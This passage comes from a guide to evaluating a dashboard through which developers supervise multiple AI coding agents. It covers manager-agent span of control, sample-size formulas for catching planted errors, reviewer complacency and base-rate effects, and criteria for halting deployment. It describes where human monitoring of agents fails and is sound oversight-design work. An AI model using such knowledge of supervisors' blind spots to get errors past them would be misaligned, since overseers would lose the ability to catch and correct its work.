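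Robot operators have shown the same pattern. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) found in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* that people running a simulated search and rescue mission performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve than with eight. Workload rose throughout, so workload measurements didn't show where performance peaked.

Manager agents can also have too many agents to direct. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a project in which a manager agent directed two, four or eight coding agents. With eight, the team changed more files, but the manager divided the work less carefully and the extra activity didn't produce steady progress. If the shop uses an orchestrator, it therefore has to vary both the number of agents under the orchestrator and the number the person sees.

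### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose developers catch 60% of planted errors with their terminals, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 75% with the dashboard. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for comparing two separate groups:

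judgements per interface = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 152

The 0.675 is the average of the two catch rates, and 0.325 is one minus that average. The shop needs about 152 independent judgements of planted errors with each interface, or 304 in all. If one result in four contains a planted error, people must review 608 results per interface. At five minutes each, that takes about 51 hours per interface.

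Small studies fall far short of this. In their controlled comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues collected 24 judgements of wrong answers per screen. Even if all 24 had been independent, a test of that size would detect a rise from 60% to 75% only about one time in five.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent. A careful developer who has caught seven errors will probably catch the eighth, so the eighth judgement reveals more about that developer than about the dashboard. If each person judges m errors, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the shop needs:

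judgements per interface = 152 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, which is an assumption that the shop should check in a small trial, the numbers are:

| Planted errors per person | People per interface | Total judgements per interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 4 | 61 | 244 |
| 8 | 46 | 368 |
| 20 | 37 | 740 |

Increasing the errors each person judges from 8 to 20 doubles the total reviewing but reduces the number of people needed by only nine. The shop needs at least 31 people per interface, however many errors each person judges. It can usually use fewer people if everyone tries both interfaces, because each person's results on one can be compared with their own results on the other. Half of them should start with the dashboard, and everyone needs new tasks for the second interface.

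The planted errors can also be too alike. Peh and colleagues point out that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get, and that several questions about one case should count as a unit. If all 46 people judge the same eight errors, the shop learns much more about those eight than about errors in general.

### What a short session can't show

A volunteer who supervises agents for an hour isn't tired, has no other work waiting, and knows that someone is watching, unlike a developer on an ordinary afternoon, who has been responding to agents since nine and has just come back from a meeting.

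Results from a developer's first session can be worse or better than later ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about one and a half times its earlier level as they gained experience, so an early test would have missed most of the gain. But people become less careful with practice, as Anthropic's paid testers did after dozens of permission prompts. The shop should therefore test developers in their first week and again a month or two later, towards the end of a working day.

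Rare failures are harder to study. In a laboratory, half the results may be wrong, while at work it may be one in 50. In a simplified form of a rule that Peh and colleagues give, a person should reject a result when the evidence for an error is stronger than:

(share of correct results / share of wrong results) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 in the laboratory and 4.9 at work. Sensible people therefore accept more of what they check at work, and miss more errors, even if they are just as attentive. Planting a few errors in real work would give a more realistic estimate of how many errors people miss, provided that developers have agreed to it and a program removes every planted error before customers can see it.

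Ruling out a disaster that happens once in 1,000 sessions would take about 3,000 sessions without one, which is too many for a test of reasonable size. The shop has to rely on permissions and backups for such failures.

Test results also become outdated when the agents' model changes. A newer agent may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to notice, and planted errors copied from an older model may no longer resemble the ones supervisors will face. After each change of model, testers need to run the agents without a supervisor again, plant new errors and repeat the test on at least a small scale.

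### Results that should stop a deployment

A high average score can hide a dangerous mistake. Peh and colleagues cite a medical school where many students with high overall marks in a clinical exam had missed steps essential to patient safety. Their own scoring caps the result after a serious failure, however good the rest of the work is. They count an error as serious if it would mislead the recipient or harm the organization, a marker can point to it, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it.

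The shop should set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain the bad ones away. It should hold back the dashboard if:

- a leak of customer data, an unapproved payment or a similar serious failure got past both the person and the automatic controls, even once;
- people caught fewer planted errors than with the terminals, or the results are too uncertain to rule out a drop the shop couldn't accept;
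- people caught more errors only because they rejected more of everything;
- people accepted more results but completed no more correct work;
- people were as confident in the wrong results they accepted as in the correct ones;
- the dashboard showed a stalled agent as working, or an unchecked result as checked;
- someone couldn't stop all the agents within the time limit, or stopping them damaged data;
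- people caught clearly fewer errors in the later test than in the first week;
- one group, such as people who use screen readers, did much worse than the rest;
- the agents' model, tools or permissions have changed since the test, and nobody has repeated it.
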